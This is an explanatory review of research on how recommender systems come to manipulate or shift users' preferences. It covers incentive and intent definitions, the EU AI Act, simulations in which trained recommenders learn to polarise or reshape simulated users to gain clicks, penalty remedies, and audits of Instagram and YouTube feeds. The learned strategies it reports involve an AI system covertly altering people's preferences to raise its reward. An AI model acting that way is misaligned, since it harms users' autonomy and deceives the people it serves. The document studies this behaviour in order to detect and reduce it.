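A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. To find an incentive to influence users, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's choices, through a change in the user, to the reward. It is often unclear what the diagram should contain, for example whether to treat a person's beliefs and preferences as separate. Reading the written objective isn't enough to find an incentive either, since a language model may learn manipulative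 phrases just because they occur in the novels and web pages it learns to imitate.

A system can have an incentive to manipulate people and never do so, because training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive, since a system with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, say exactly what would manipulate someone. That example is far-fetched, and Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from incentives. Removing an incentive is therefore a sensible precaution, although finding one proves little about what a system does.

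To judge intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They note that there is no agreed way to measure this, and that the world models in language models and model-free recommenders are hard to access. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent has a different problem, because systems in training sometimes try actions at random to learn their effects. If one of these actions happened to be covert and harmful and increased the reward, it would count as manipulation even if the system never repeated it.

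Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could measure it by asking people, but people often don't know how a system works, and asking whether an app changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people would have to be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. A viewer may know that an algorithm picks her videos but not what it predicts about her or how engineers trained it.

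Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it but doesn't accept it has been coerced. Ashton and Franklin (2022) disagree in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, arguing that a person can understand exactly how an influence works and still be manipulated by it. Autoplay seems to be an example, since many people know why the next video starts by itself and watch it anyway, though nobody forces them to.

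Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the viewer's tastes change over a year of using the app, some of that change would have happened anyway. One research group estimated "natural" changes in preference from what would happen if a recommender picked items at random. But a random feed also influences people, and nobody has shown that the tastes it would produce are the right ones. If people would drift to the political left or right without a recommender, treating that drift as harmless is a political judgement.

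Ashton and Franklin would look instead at people's preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably welcome a recommender that changed this taste. The viewer might enjoy quarrels but wish she didn't. Asking people about such wishes would help separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, but Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could also change what people wish they liked.

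### Manipulation without an intent to manipulate

How much the intent axis matters depends on which account of manipulation is right. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. On this account, if the app's bias toward unfinished stories is only a side effect, nobody has manipulated the viewer, even if she sleeps badly as a result. If the bias is a learned strategy, the answer depends on whether functional intent satisfies the definition.

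Other accounts require less. Carroll and colleagues report that for Baron, a manipulator doesn't have to be aware of an intent to manipulate, and only has to pursue some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Michael Klenk, another philosopher, describes manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants to influence someone but doesn't care whether the method helps that person see good reasons for what they do.

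Both accounts still require an aim, but a company that wants people to watch for longer has one. If its managers choose whatever ranking keeps people watching, without considering how it does so, they could be manipulating viewers without having planned any particular trick. Under these accounts, one can discuss manipulation by a recommender without first deciding whether software has intentions.

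Lawyers use the word "reckless" more narrowly. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law that Ashton quotes, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Managers who never looked for a risk might be negligent instead. Ignorance is harder to excuse when a product has many users. If a feature has a one in 100,000 chance of seriously harming each user, and a million people use it, the company should expect it to seriously harm about ten of them.

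In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls manipulation an influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Manipulators exploit missing information or common biases, such as a focus on the short term. Sunstein likes recommendation algorithms, and is grateful when one recommends a new book on constitutional law. On his account, there would be no problem with suggesting a series that a viewer would choose on reflection, but a feed that keeps her watching only because she is too tired to think about stopping might well be manipulative. His definition does not mention intent, although his talk of manipulators who exploit people suggests that he usually assumes a person is responsible.

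### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

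A regulator does not have to prove that a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. Under the Act's introductory recitals, the company need not have intended the significant harm either. The recitals make an allowance for distortion caused by factors outside the system that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled.

In guidelines published in February 2025, which do not bind courts, the European Commission interpreted "purposefully" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that objectively aim to do so. Although the word seems to require intent, under this interpretation the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to. The guidelines exclude ordinary lawful persuasion from the ban.

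The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most of what a feed does. An hour of lost sleep probably would not qualify by itself, and a regulator would also have to show that the viewer would have gone to bed without the feed.

### Whether talk of machine intent excuses people

If the recommender intended to keep the viewer awake, a company might say that it had no such intention itself. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this defense and write that a system's intent, as they use the term, has no bearing on its moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe even when the systems behave unpredictably.

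As Ashton describes the law, an algorithm is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, and an owner who deliberately uses one to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. It is harder to assign guilt when an algorithm learns harmful behaviour nobody asked for. An accomplice is normally guilty only if someone else has committed a crime, and an algorithm can't commit one, so possibly nobody is guilty.

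Refusing to speak of machine intent could widen this gap. Some offences require intent. "Spoofing" in financial markets, for example, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. If a trading program learned to do this by itself, and the law held that programs have no intent, prosecutors might struggle to prove an offence. Ashton thinks a workable test for intent in algorithms would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their systems were doing. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

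In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over a program's trades by looking at what its programmer had known when he wrote it, because a program of that kind always gives the same output for the same input. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had left the program without market data, and it sold at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer had set that price nine months earlier as a fallback for an empty market. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the buyers had made a mistake that the seller knew about. The court found no proof that the programmer had meant to profit from such a mistake, and the exchange lost.

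The same inquiry would reveal little about a recommender that learned to favour unfinished stories, since its programmers did not have this behaviour in mind when they wrote the training code. But companies test their rankings after training and decide which versions to keep. What managers knew about a version's effects when they kept it would be better evidence of what they intended.

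## Mathematical models and simulated users

Suppose, using invented figures, that a recommender shows a viewer one video in each of ten rounds and can choose either varied videos or provocative ones. She has a 50% chance of clicking on any varied video. Her chance of clicking on a provocative video is 30% the first time and 60% after that, because the first one raises her interest.

| What the recommender shows | Clicks in round 1 | Clicks in each later round | Total over ten rounds |
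|---|---|---|---|
| Varied videos | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Provocative videos | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| Provocative videos, if they left her interest unchanged | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

A recommender that maximises clicks in the next round shows varied videos, which get 0.5 clicks in that round, compared with 0.3 for provocative ones. One that maximises clicks over all ten rounds shows provocative videos, because it loses 0.2 clicks in the first round but gains 0.1 in each of the other nine. This is long-horizon optimisation. The two choices are level at 1.5 clicks each after three rounds, so a horizon of four rounds is enough to favour provocative videos.

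Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a click for each round of delay. At 0, only the next click counts. If the rounds never ended, provocative videos would have the higher total discounted value at any discount factor above two-thirds.

In the last row of the table, provocative videos no longer change the viewer. They now earn 3.0 clicks, compared with 5.0 for varied videos, so the ten-round recommender shows varied videos too. It had shown provocative videos only because they changed the viewer.

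Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

This differs slightly from retraining the recommender so that tomorrow's clicks no longer count. A recommender might show the viewer a jazz video that she will probably skip, to find out whether she likes jazz. It would stop if tomorrow's clicks didn't count, even though finding out what someone likes is not tampering. It would still show the video if jazz videos had no effect on her taste, so the definition correctly doesn't count this as tampering.

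The definition applies whether or not the change is bad. If a recommender shows a chess video to people who rarely click on chess, because some of them come to love the game and watch it for years, it also exploits user tampering.

### The path through the user's interests

To see where the opportunity for tampering comes from, Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. The simplest diagram of a recommender has one kind of path:

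recommendation → record of the user's clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use this path. But the diagram leaves something out, as an example with two students shows. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that the record doesn't capture. Since reading can change a person's interests, it also needs an arrow into that circle from the recommendation, which creates a second path:

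recommendation → user's interests → later record of clicks → later reward

A system has an instrumental control incentive on anything that lies along a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Here it has one on the user's interests, because its choices can change the reward by changing those interests. The incentive alone doesn't show that any available change would increase the reward. If the first provocative video had raised the viewer's clicks only to 0.5, the arrows would be the same, but ten rounds would have brought 4.8 clicks, and changing the viewer's interests would not have increased the reward.

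Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when some change in the user's interests would increase the expected reward. They argue that it is learnable in practically all the leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They claim only that these recommenders have an opportunity to tamper with users, not that they do so.

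Removing the second path is difficult. Researchers have proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, but several of these require that the system's records reveal nothing about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. For a recommender, that quantity is the user's interests, and a recommender with no information about them would be useless. Another remedy is to build a model of the user's interests at the start and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the user does. Because the model stays fixed, someone who later became interested in politics through her own reading would keep getting a feed with hardly any politics.

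### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it will see next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study what happens when they do. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs.

A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what a given user clicks on or by changing who uses the service. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the readers who stay may be easier to predict, which raises the recommender's accuracy. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision-warning system for drivers changes its own data by preventing some collisions.

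Krueger and colleagues use three terms to describe how far a system takes advantage of such a shift:

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is **revealed** if the system, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would produce it.
- It is **pursued** if the system actually behaves that way.

A system has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. The training method can't detect this incentive unless it tracks which readers return. Even if it does, the system may not pursue the incentive, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard. A system that pursues an incentive because of the results comes close to having functional intent.

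Krueger and colleagues designed tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives, and made them so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. In the first test, a program predicts two numbers in every round, and its score is its squared error, so lower is better. Both numbers are random and average 0. The second has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², but it is exactly 0 if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round.

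The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. If a program predicts p for a number with an average of 0 and a variance of v, its expected squared error is v + p². Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected error in this round and reduces it by σ² in the next. This lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a program that always predicts 0 has an expected error of 2 per round, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number has an expected error of about 1.25.

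Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and programs trained this way almost never learned to predict more than 0.5. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, without changing how they measured error. With a large enough population, the programs often did learn to predict more than 0.5. When a program happened to drift above that level, the first number in its next round was easy to predict, so it did well in the comparison and was copied.

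The second test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The programs were trained to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. Population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent comparisons between programs. Q-learning, a standard method that involves no selection between programs, also led to mostly cooperative play in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to set up particular starting conditions to get this result. A system designed to ignore future rewards can therefore still behave as if they counted.

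Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a program makes the next round easier, a different program benefits. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training. It worked less well when a population of only ten programs was compared after every round, and those programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

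Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate. Among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, it also changed readers' interests faster and further, but at lower accuracy it was associated with smaller shifts. Context swapping did not significantly change the shifts, perhaps because the audiences had become so different that a recommender that suited one did not suit the next.

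### Whether A/B testing works like a selection loop

A/B testing a ranking is also a selection process. A company gives different versions to different groups of users and starts the next test from the version that performed best.

Suppose a company tests a version that shows varied videos against one that shows provocative videos, using the figures from the ten-round example. The varied version gets more clicks over two rounds (1.0 to 0.9), but the provocative version gets more over five (2.7 to 2.5). After a five-round test, the company would keep the provocative version, even if its engineers had trained both versions to predict only the next click.

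The comparison with A/B tests is an analogy, since Krueger and colleagues tested a training algorithm and their paper does not discuss A/B tests. Their algorithm repeatedly and automatically compared up to 1,000 programs on a single score. A company compares a handful of versions, and its staff may reject one that brings in more clicks but also more complaints. If the company also reassigns users at random before each test, each version is tested on people whose habits other versions helped form, which has much the same effect as context swapping. A test also can't select for an effect that appears only after the test ends.

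The comparison is most convincing when the habits form within days, each person uses the same version throughout, and the winner is chosen on a single metric.

### Recommenders that polarise simulated users

Krueger and colleagues used a simple recommender with no long-term objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans used reinforcement learning to train one to collect as many clicks as possible over 30 recommendations. For each recommendation, it could choose a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users had different starting tastes. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest.

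In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, partisan users could change in only one way. Seeing posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is a simplified version of a research finding that exposure to opposing views sometimes made people more polarised.

The recommender used roughly its first seven or eight posts to identify which side a user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, although users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it switched to the user's own side and got the extra clicks. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users alike, including partisan users it had not been trained on. The centrist is a rough control, because the rule gave the recommender no useful way to change him. The recommender showed him what he had liked from the start.

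Polarising users gained the recommender few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that picked sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. The alternative collected a similar number of clicks. This may be because the strong left user would click on 12 of 30 left-wing posts even if he stayed as he was at the beginning. If he reached the 75% limit halfway through, he would click on about 11 of the remaining 15 left-wing posts, in addition to the few clicks he made in the first half.

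Even so, the recommender learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it. Training can find a strategy that has only a small advantage, and a company might be able to give up such a strategy without losing much, if it knew the strategy was there.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, given enough training. Large services would need versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment found a rewarding strategy in an artificial world, but an industrial system might not find a similar one.

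### Penalising changes in preference

If training can reward a system for changing people, one response is to penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users whose tastes were represented as points on a circle. All the users started near the same point. The researchers made users more predictable at certain other points, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there.

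They then scored the same recommendations in three ways. The first score measures how much the users, with their changed tastes, engaged with the items. The second measures how well the items would have suited the users' original tastes. The third measures how well the items would have suited the tastes the users would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random.

| Score | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with penalty |
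|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement of the users as they became | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value to the users with their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value to the users with "random feed" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to a part of the circle far from where they started. By the end, it was showing them content they would have got nothing out of with their original tastes. A company that looked only at its engagement figures (the first row) would have chosen this recommender.

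For the penalised version, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on all three scores with equal weight. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the ordinary long-horizon recommender, though they call the loss slight. It was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted one. The engagement a company would lose by adopting the penalised version therefore depends a great deal on which system it already has.

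Real users' tastes can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen, then trained recommenders using its predictions. On the sum of the three scores, the penalised recommender still did far better, at 15.52 against 3.36. But the inferences made the worst behaviour look milder than it was. The original long-horizon recommender's estimated total was 8.91, while its true total was 6.33. The method also requires an assumption about how people's choices follow from their tastes, which a company would have to guess for real users.

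The hardest part is deciding what to measure a change against. Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender for moving people away from "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. If the safe option is to keep people as they were, the penalty gives the system an incentive to stop them from developing new interests. The starting point is also unclear. Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier recommenders have already influenced the users in a company's records, so the users' "original" tastes may be partly a product of the same service.

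Ideally, they would compare a user with someone who could consider everything available and choose freely. The random feed is a practical substitute, although it would favour whatever creators upload most. Any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes.

### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin object that no comparison of this kind can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They would judge a change by people's meta-preferences, meaning what people wish they liked.

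Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, which makes them a better guide. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch, but it probably won't change their wish to be healthy. People also care about how their tastes change. The viewer might be glad to become interested in politics by reading about it, but angry to learn that a feed had caused the same interest to get more clicks from her.

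Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to change their preferences and ask for consent before showing it. Film classification already does something a little like this by warning people about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also show people what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred from someone's viewing that they love 1970s musicals, they could say that they don't, and the system could treat the musicals they watched as exceptions.

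Correcting an inference seems practical. Asking for consent is harder, because the system would have to know how each video would affect each person, and recommenders are not very accurate about individuals even at predicting clicks. Few people would want to answer a question before every video, so a service could instead ask occasionally about broad changes, such as whether a viewer would like to become more or less interested in quarrels. Her answers could replace the random feed as the standard for judging her recommendations, unless earlier recommendations had already changed those wishes too.

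### Short-sighted systems change people too

Training recommenders to optimize only for the next click may not prevent these problems. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained this way still moved users towards the same region as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

The ten-round example shows how this can happen. Suppose the short-sighted recommender tries one provocative video at random, as such systems sometimes do to learn. The viewer's interest rises, and she will now click on 60% of provocative videos, compared with 50% of varied ones, so the system shows her provocative videos from then on. The change in her taste was a side effect of one random choice, and the system never gave up a click to bring it about.

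Training a system to be short-sighted therefore removes one incentive for it to change people, but does not prevent changes that happen without that incentive. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a system without an incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They think this is mostly good, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

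The example also shows a weakness in the definition of user tampering. If videos had left her interest unchanged, the short-sighted recommender would have gone back to varied videos after its experiment. In the example it doesn't, so it meets the definition of exploiting user tampering, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for changing her. The definition can be used to reliably identify systems whose behaviour depends on their effects on people, but telling a learned strategy from a side effect requires a further check, such as whether the system ever accepts fewer clicks now in return for more later.

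### Telling better predictions from changed users

A company whose click rate rises after it installs a new algorithm might conclude that the algorithm understands its users better. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) offers a benchmark for testing that conclusion. The benchmark calculates users' initial preferences, collects training data, trains each algorithm and lets it interact with users. It then computes a "Manipulation Score" and measures how far preferences have shifted.

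The researchers ran several representative algorithms on synthetic and real-world datasets. A high click rate did not necessarily mean that an algorithm had learned users' initial preferences better, because some clicks came from prompting users to choose items they had not initially favoured. The training data strongly affected how manipulative an algorithm was, and this effect was greater for more powerful algorithms.

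These results are a good reason not to treat clicks as proof of understanding. The word "manipulation" is more doubtful, because a person who clicks on something she did not initially favour may have discovered that she likes it. The benchmark has to treat initial preferences as the standard, the same choice that caused problems for the preference penalty. Some of the datasets are real, but a record of past behaviour can't contain people's reactions to recommendations they never saw.

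### A model fitted to real retweets

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, start from what people did on a real platform. They collected retweets of Italian politicians, parties and news outlets on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They kept only consistently active users, which left between about 7,400 and 9,400 people a month and between 75 and 90 prominent accounts. For each user and account, their model calculates:

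expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of those posts that come from the account × chance of retweeting one

Six adjustable numbers control these quantities. One sets how much the feed favours accounts that similar users have retweeted. Pisani and colleagues fitted the numbers separately for each month, using the accounts' actual posting and the users' retweets from the month before. In 54 of 55 months, the model came closer to the real retweets than a forecast that everyone would repeat the previous month's retweets. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown.

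The researchers then changed the feed but kept the users' behaviour the same. To imitate a chronological feed, they showed users only accounts they had retweeted the month before, each in proportion to how much it posted. Users made on average 1.5 fewer retweets a month, a change in the same direction as in a field experiment on X, although engagement rose in about a third of the months. Users also spread their retweets over more accounts. Segregation, or how far accounts fall into groups with separate audiences, decreased in every run when all users had the new feed, and in 86% of runs when only a tenth of them had it.

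Pisani and colleagues also looked for a change that a company might accept more readily. They halved the weight the feed gave to user similarity and posting frequency. Engagement rose by 3.8 retweets per user, but diversity and segregation improved only about a tenth as much as they did with the chronological feed.

Because it uses real data, this model is more informative about an actual public debate than the simulations with invented users. But the data contain only retweets, so the model has to infer what people saw. A user who seldom retweeted an account may have seen few of its posts, or may have seen many and disliked them. The model's formulas determine which of these it infers. The model tracked monthly changes in engagement closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but was less accurate on segregation, at 0.61.

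The model also excludes slower kinds of adaptation. Users can't start retweeting an account they ignored the month before. Accounts post the same things whatever the feed promotes, so the results would not show a politician becoming angrier because angry posts spread further. The model doesn't address intention either, since its results would be the same whether Twitter's engineers had wanted separate audiences or had never thought about them.

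### Where the simulated responses come from

In each simulation with artificial users, the researchers decided in advance how people would respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans included a rule that opposing views polarise partisans. Krueger and colleagues included a rule that an article at the top makes its topic more interesting, and they stress that the shifts in their news service happen by construction. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. The same caution applies to language models trained on simulated users.

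Although the users in these experiments are simulated, the learning algorithms are real. The experiments can therefore show that training may produce a strategy for influencing people even when nobody designed it to, and that changing the training method can be enough to bring that strategy out.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They described most recommenders up to then as short-sighted, but saw a growing trend towards long-term engagement, with notable work on it at YouTube and Meta. Whether a long-horizon system at such a company would learn to change its users depends partly on how strongly people respond, and small differences can matter. If the first provocative video had raised the viewer's clicks to 0.52 instead of 0.6, provocative videos would have earned 4.98 clicks over ten rounds,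 and even the ten-round recommender would have shown her varied ones.

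## Audits of what deployed feeds show

Unlike simulations, audits record what a deployed service shows, either to real people or to test accounts. An audit of the video app might find that 20 of every 100 videos in the viewer's feed are quarrels. That alone wouldn't show whether the ranking favours quarrels, because the creators she follows might post them at that rate anyway. Auditors therefore need something to compare the feed with, and the audit's reliability depends on the quality of that comparison.

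### How to measure amplification

If a chronological feed would have shown the viewer 10 quarrels in 100 videos instead of 20, the ranking has amplified quarrels by 100%. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, counted people instead of posts. Their measure amounts to:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

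Suppose that on a given day, 15% of people with a ranked feed and 10% of people with a chronological feed see at least one of a party's tweets. Dividing 15 by 10 and subtracting 1 gives 0.5, so the party's amplification is 50%. An amplification of 0% means both groups are equally likely to see the tweets, and a negative value means the ranking has made them less visible. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

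A chronological feed is a convenient comparison, but it favours accounts that post often. If someone follows a politician who tweets twice a day and a newspaper that tweets a hundred times, the politician will seldom appear near the top. Compared with that feed, a ranking that moves the politician up amplifies her, even if it only offsets the newspaper's volume.

### One new Instagram account

The simplest audit uses a single test account. The nonprofit Ekō tried this between the two rounds of Brazil's 2026 presidential election. The runoff candidates were President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on the left, and Flávio Bolsonaro, on the right. Ekō opened a new Instagram account on 14 October, followed both candidates and their parties, and viewed some posts without liking or commenting on them.

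According to Common Dreams' *Research Shows Meta Algorithm 'Actively Boosting' Bolsonaro Ahead of Brazil Election*, 37 of the 50 posts in the test (74%) supported Bolsonaro or leaned right, and 9 (18%) supported Lula or leaned left. Ekō concluded that Instagram was boosting Bolsonaro and suppressing Lula.

Those 46 posts were not independent. A recommender uses what an account has already looked at, so a few extra seconds on one early video could have skewed everything after it. Fifty posts from one account are therefore closer to a single observation than to fifty. If each of the 46 posts were a coin toss, chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in ten thousand tries, but those odds don't apply to posts that depend on each other. Opening a hundred identical accounts at the same time would have shown how much the split varied.

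The test also had no baseline for how much each side was posting. If right-wing pages were publishing four posts for every one from the left, a ranking that ignored politics would have produced roughly the split that Ekō found. An imbalance like this is plausible. *Lula ganha fôlego com vídeos de selfie na campanha do 2º turno* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reported that Lula's coalition had complained to the electoral court that people were creating numerous Instagram pages to spread joint posts for Bolsonaro.

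Ekō argued that Instagram was not just showing whatever performed best, because the left-leaning posts in the test averaged 398,000 likes, more than double the average for the right-leaning ones. But an average over nine posts can depend on one or two very popular ones, and Lula's first selfie-style video had more than 26 million views. In a count by Lula's party, which covered the candidates' own pages, Bolsonaro instead had 2.96 times as many likes and comments per post as Lula, although he had 17.2% fewer followers. The party took this as a sign that the algorithm favoured him. But his followers may simply have been more enthusiastic, in which case a ranking trained on engagement could have favoured his posts without anyone at the company intending it.

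Meta, which owns Instagram, had denied political bias before Ekō published its test. On 16 October it said that its systems do not distribute content according to ideology, and it blamed technical faults for the problems that Lula's campaign had reported. It said one fault had frozen view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries. Boston 25 News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* noted that the company did not explain why Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels had received algorithmic recommendations, which the electoral court had ruled illegal. On 20 October Meta told the court that it had put equal-treatment measures in place (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*).

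A judge had already ordered Meta, on 10 October, to list every restriction on the disputed accounts, including when and why it was imposed and whether a person or an automatic system had decided on it, according to Spider's Web's *Meta majstrowała przy wyborach prezydenckich?* (2026). That list would be better evidence than any test account could supply. The court eventually found no proof of deliberate manipulation, but it fined Meta 7.5 million reais for late and incomplete answers. Clubic's *Pourquoi le Brésil inflige 1,2 million d'euros d'amende à Meta* reported that the company never supplied figures on how many people each candidate's posts had reached. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that the feeds were balanced.

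### Accounts with an invented history

Sock puppets are automated browsers or accounts that imitate people with particular interests. Researchers control everything a puppet watches, so if large groups of puppets with different watch histories then get different recommendations, the histories caused the difference.

Early puppets on YouTube had no watch history. In two audits that used them, about 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, argued that such audits would underestimate the problem, because YouTube adapts its recommendations to what someone has watched. They trained 100,000 puppets by having each one watch 100 randomly chosen political videos of one leaning, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each puppet's homepage and followed a trail of "up next" videos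 from a fixed starting point, as autoplay would.

To grade so many videos, they looked at who shared them on Twitter. They counted how many well-known conservative accounts (C) and liberal accounts (L) those people followed:

slant = (C − L) ÷ (C + L)

If the people who tweeted a video followed 30 conservative accounts and 10 liberal ones, its slant would be (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.5, which counts as centre-right. The right-wing category starts at 0.6. The score describes a video's audience, so a dry explanation of tax law would count as right-leaning if mostly conservatives shared it.

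Haroon and colleagues reported in their 2022 preprint that recommendations matched the political leaning of the puppet's watch history, most strongly for right-leaning puppets, and became more radical along the trail. They also built a program to counter this by playing other videos in the background while the user is away. It brought the recommendations closer to the centre, though less easily for right-leaning puppets. The program can work only because YouTube responds to the watch history whether or not a person chose the videos in it.

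### Bots that copy real viewers

The recommendations a puppet receives may be partisan but still less partisan than what a real person with the same viewing history would have watched next. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed their audit to account for this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 people in the United States, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and 93 came from a group whose news viewing was mostly far-right.

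For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the person and followed fixed rules:

- **Up next:** always take the first video in the sidebar.
- **Random sidebar:** take any of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- **Random homepage:** take any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

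On average, all three rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers, grew with the amount of far-right news in a viewer's history, and was largest for the homepage rule. The trails did not become noticeably more or less extreme over the 60 videos, which contradicts the 2022 preprint's finding that radicalism rose.

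In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos of the switch, regardless of how long the bot's history was. These recommendations lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30.

### Why the two YouTube audits disagree

Both audits could be right about partisan recommendations. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers count the partisan videos among 60 that an account watches.

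| Account | Partisan videos out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Bot with a centrist history, following recommendations | 2 |
| Bot with a partisan viewer's history, following recommendations | 12 |
| The partisan viewer herself | 30 |

Haroon and colleagues would compare the first two rows and find that YouTube serves partisan videos to people with a partisan history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare the last two and find that YouTube's choices are less partisan than the viewer's own. The two findings are compatible because "biased" means something different in each audit.

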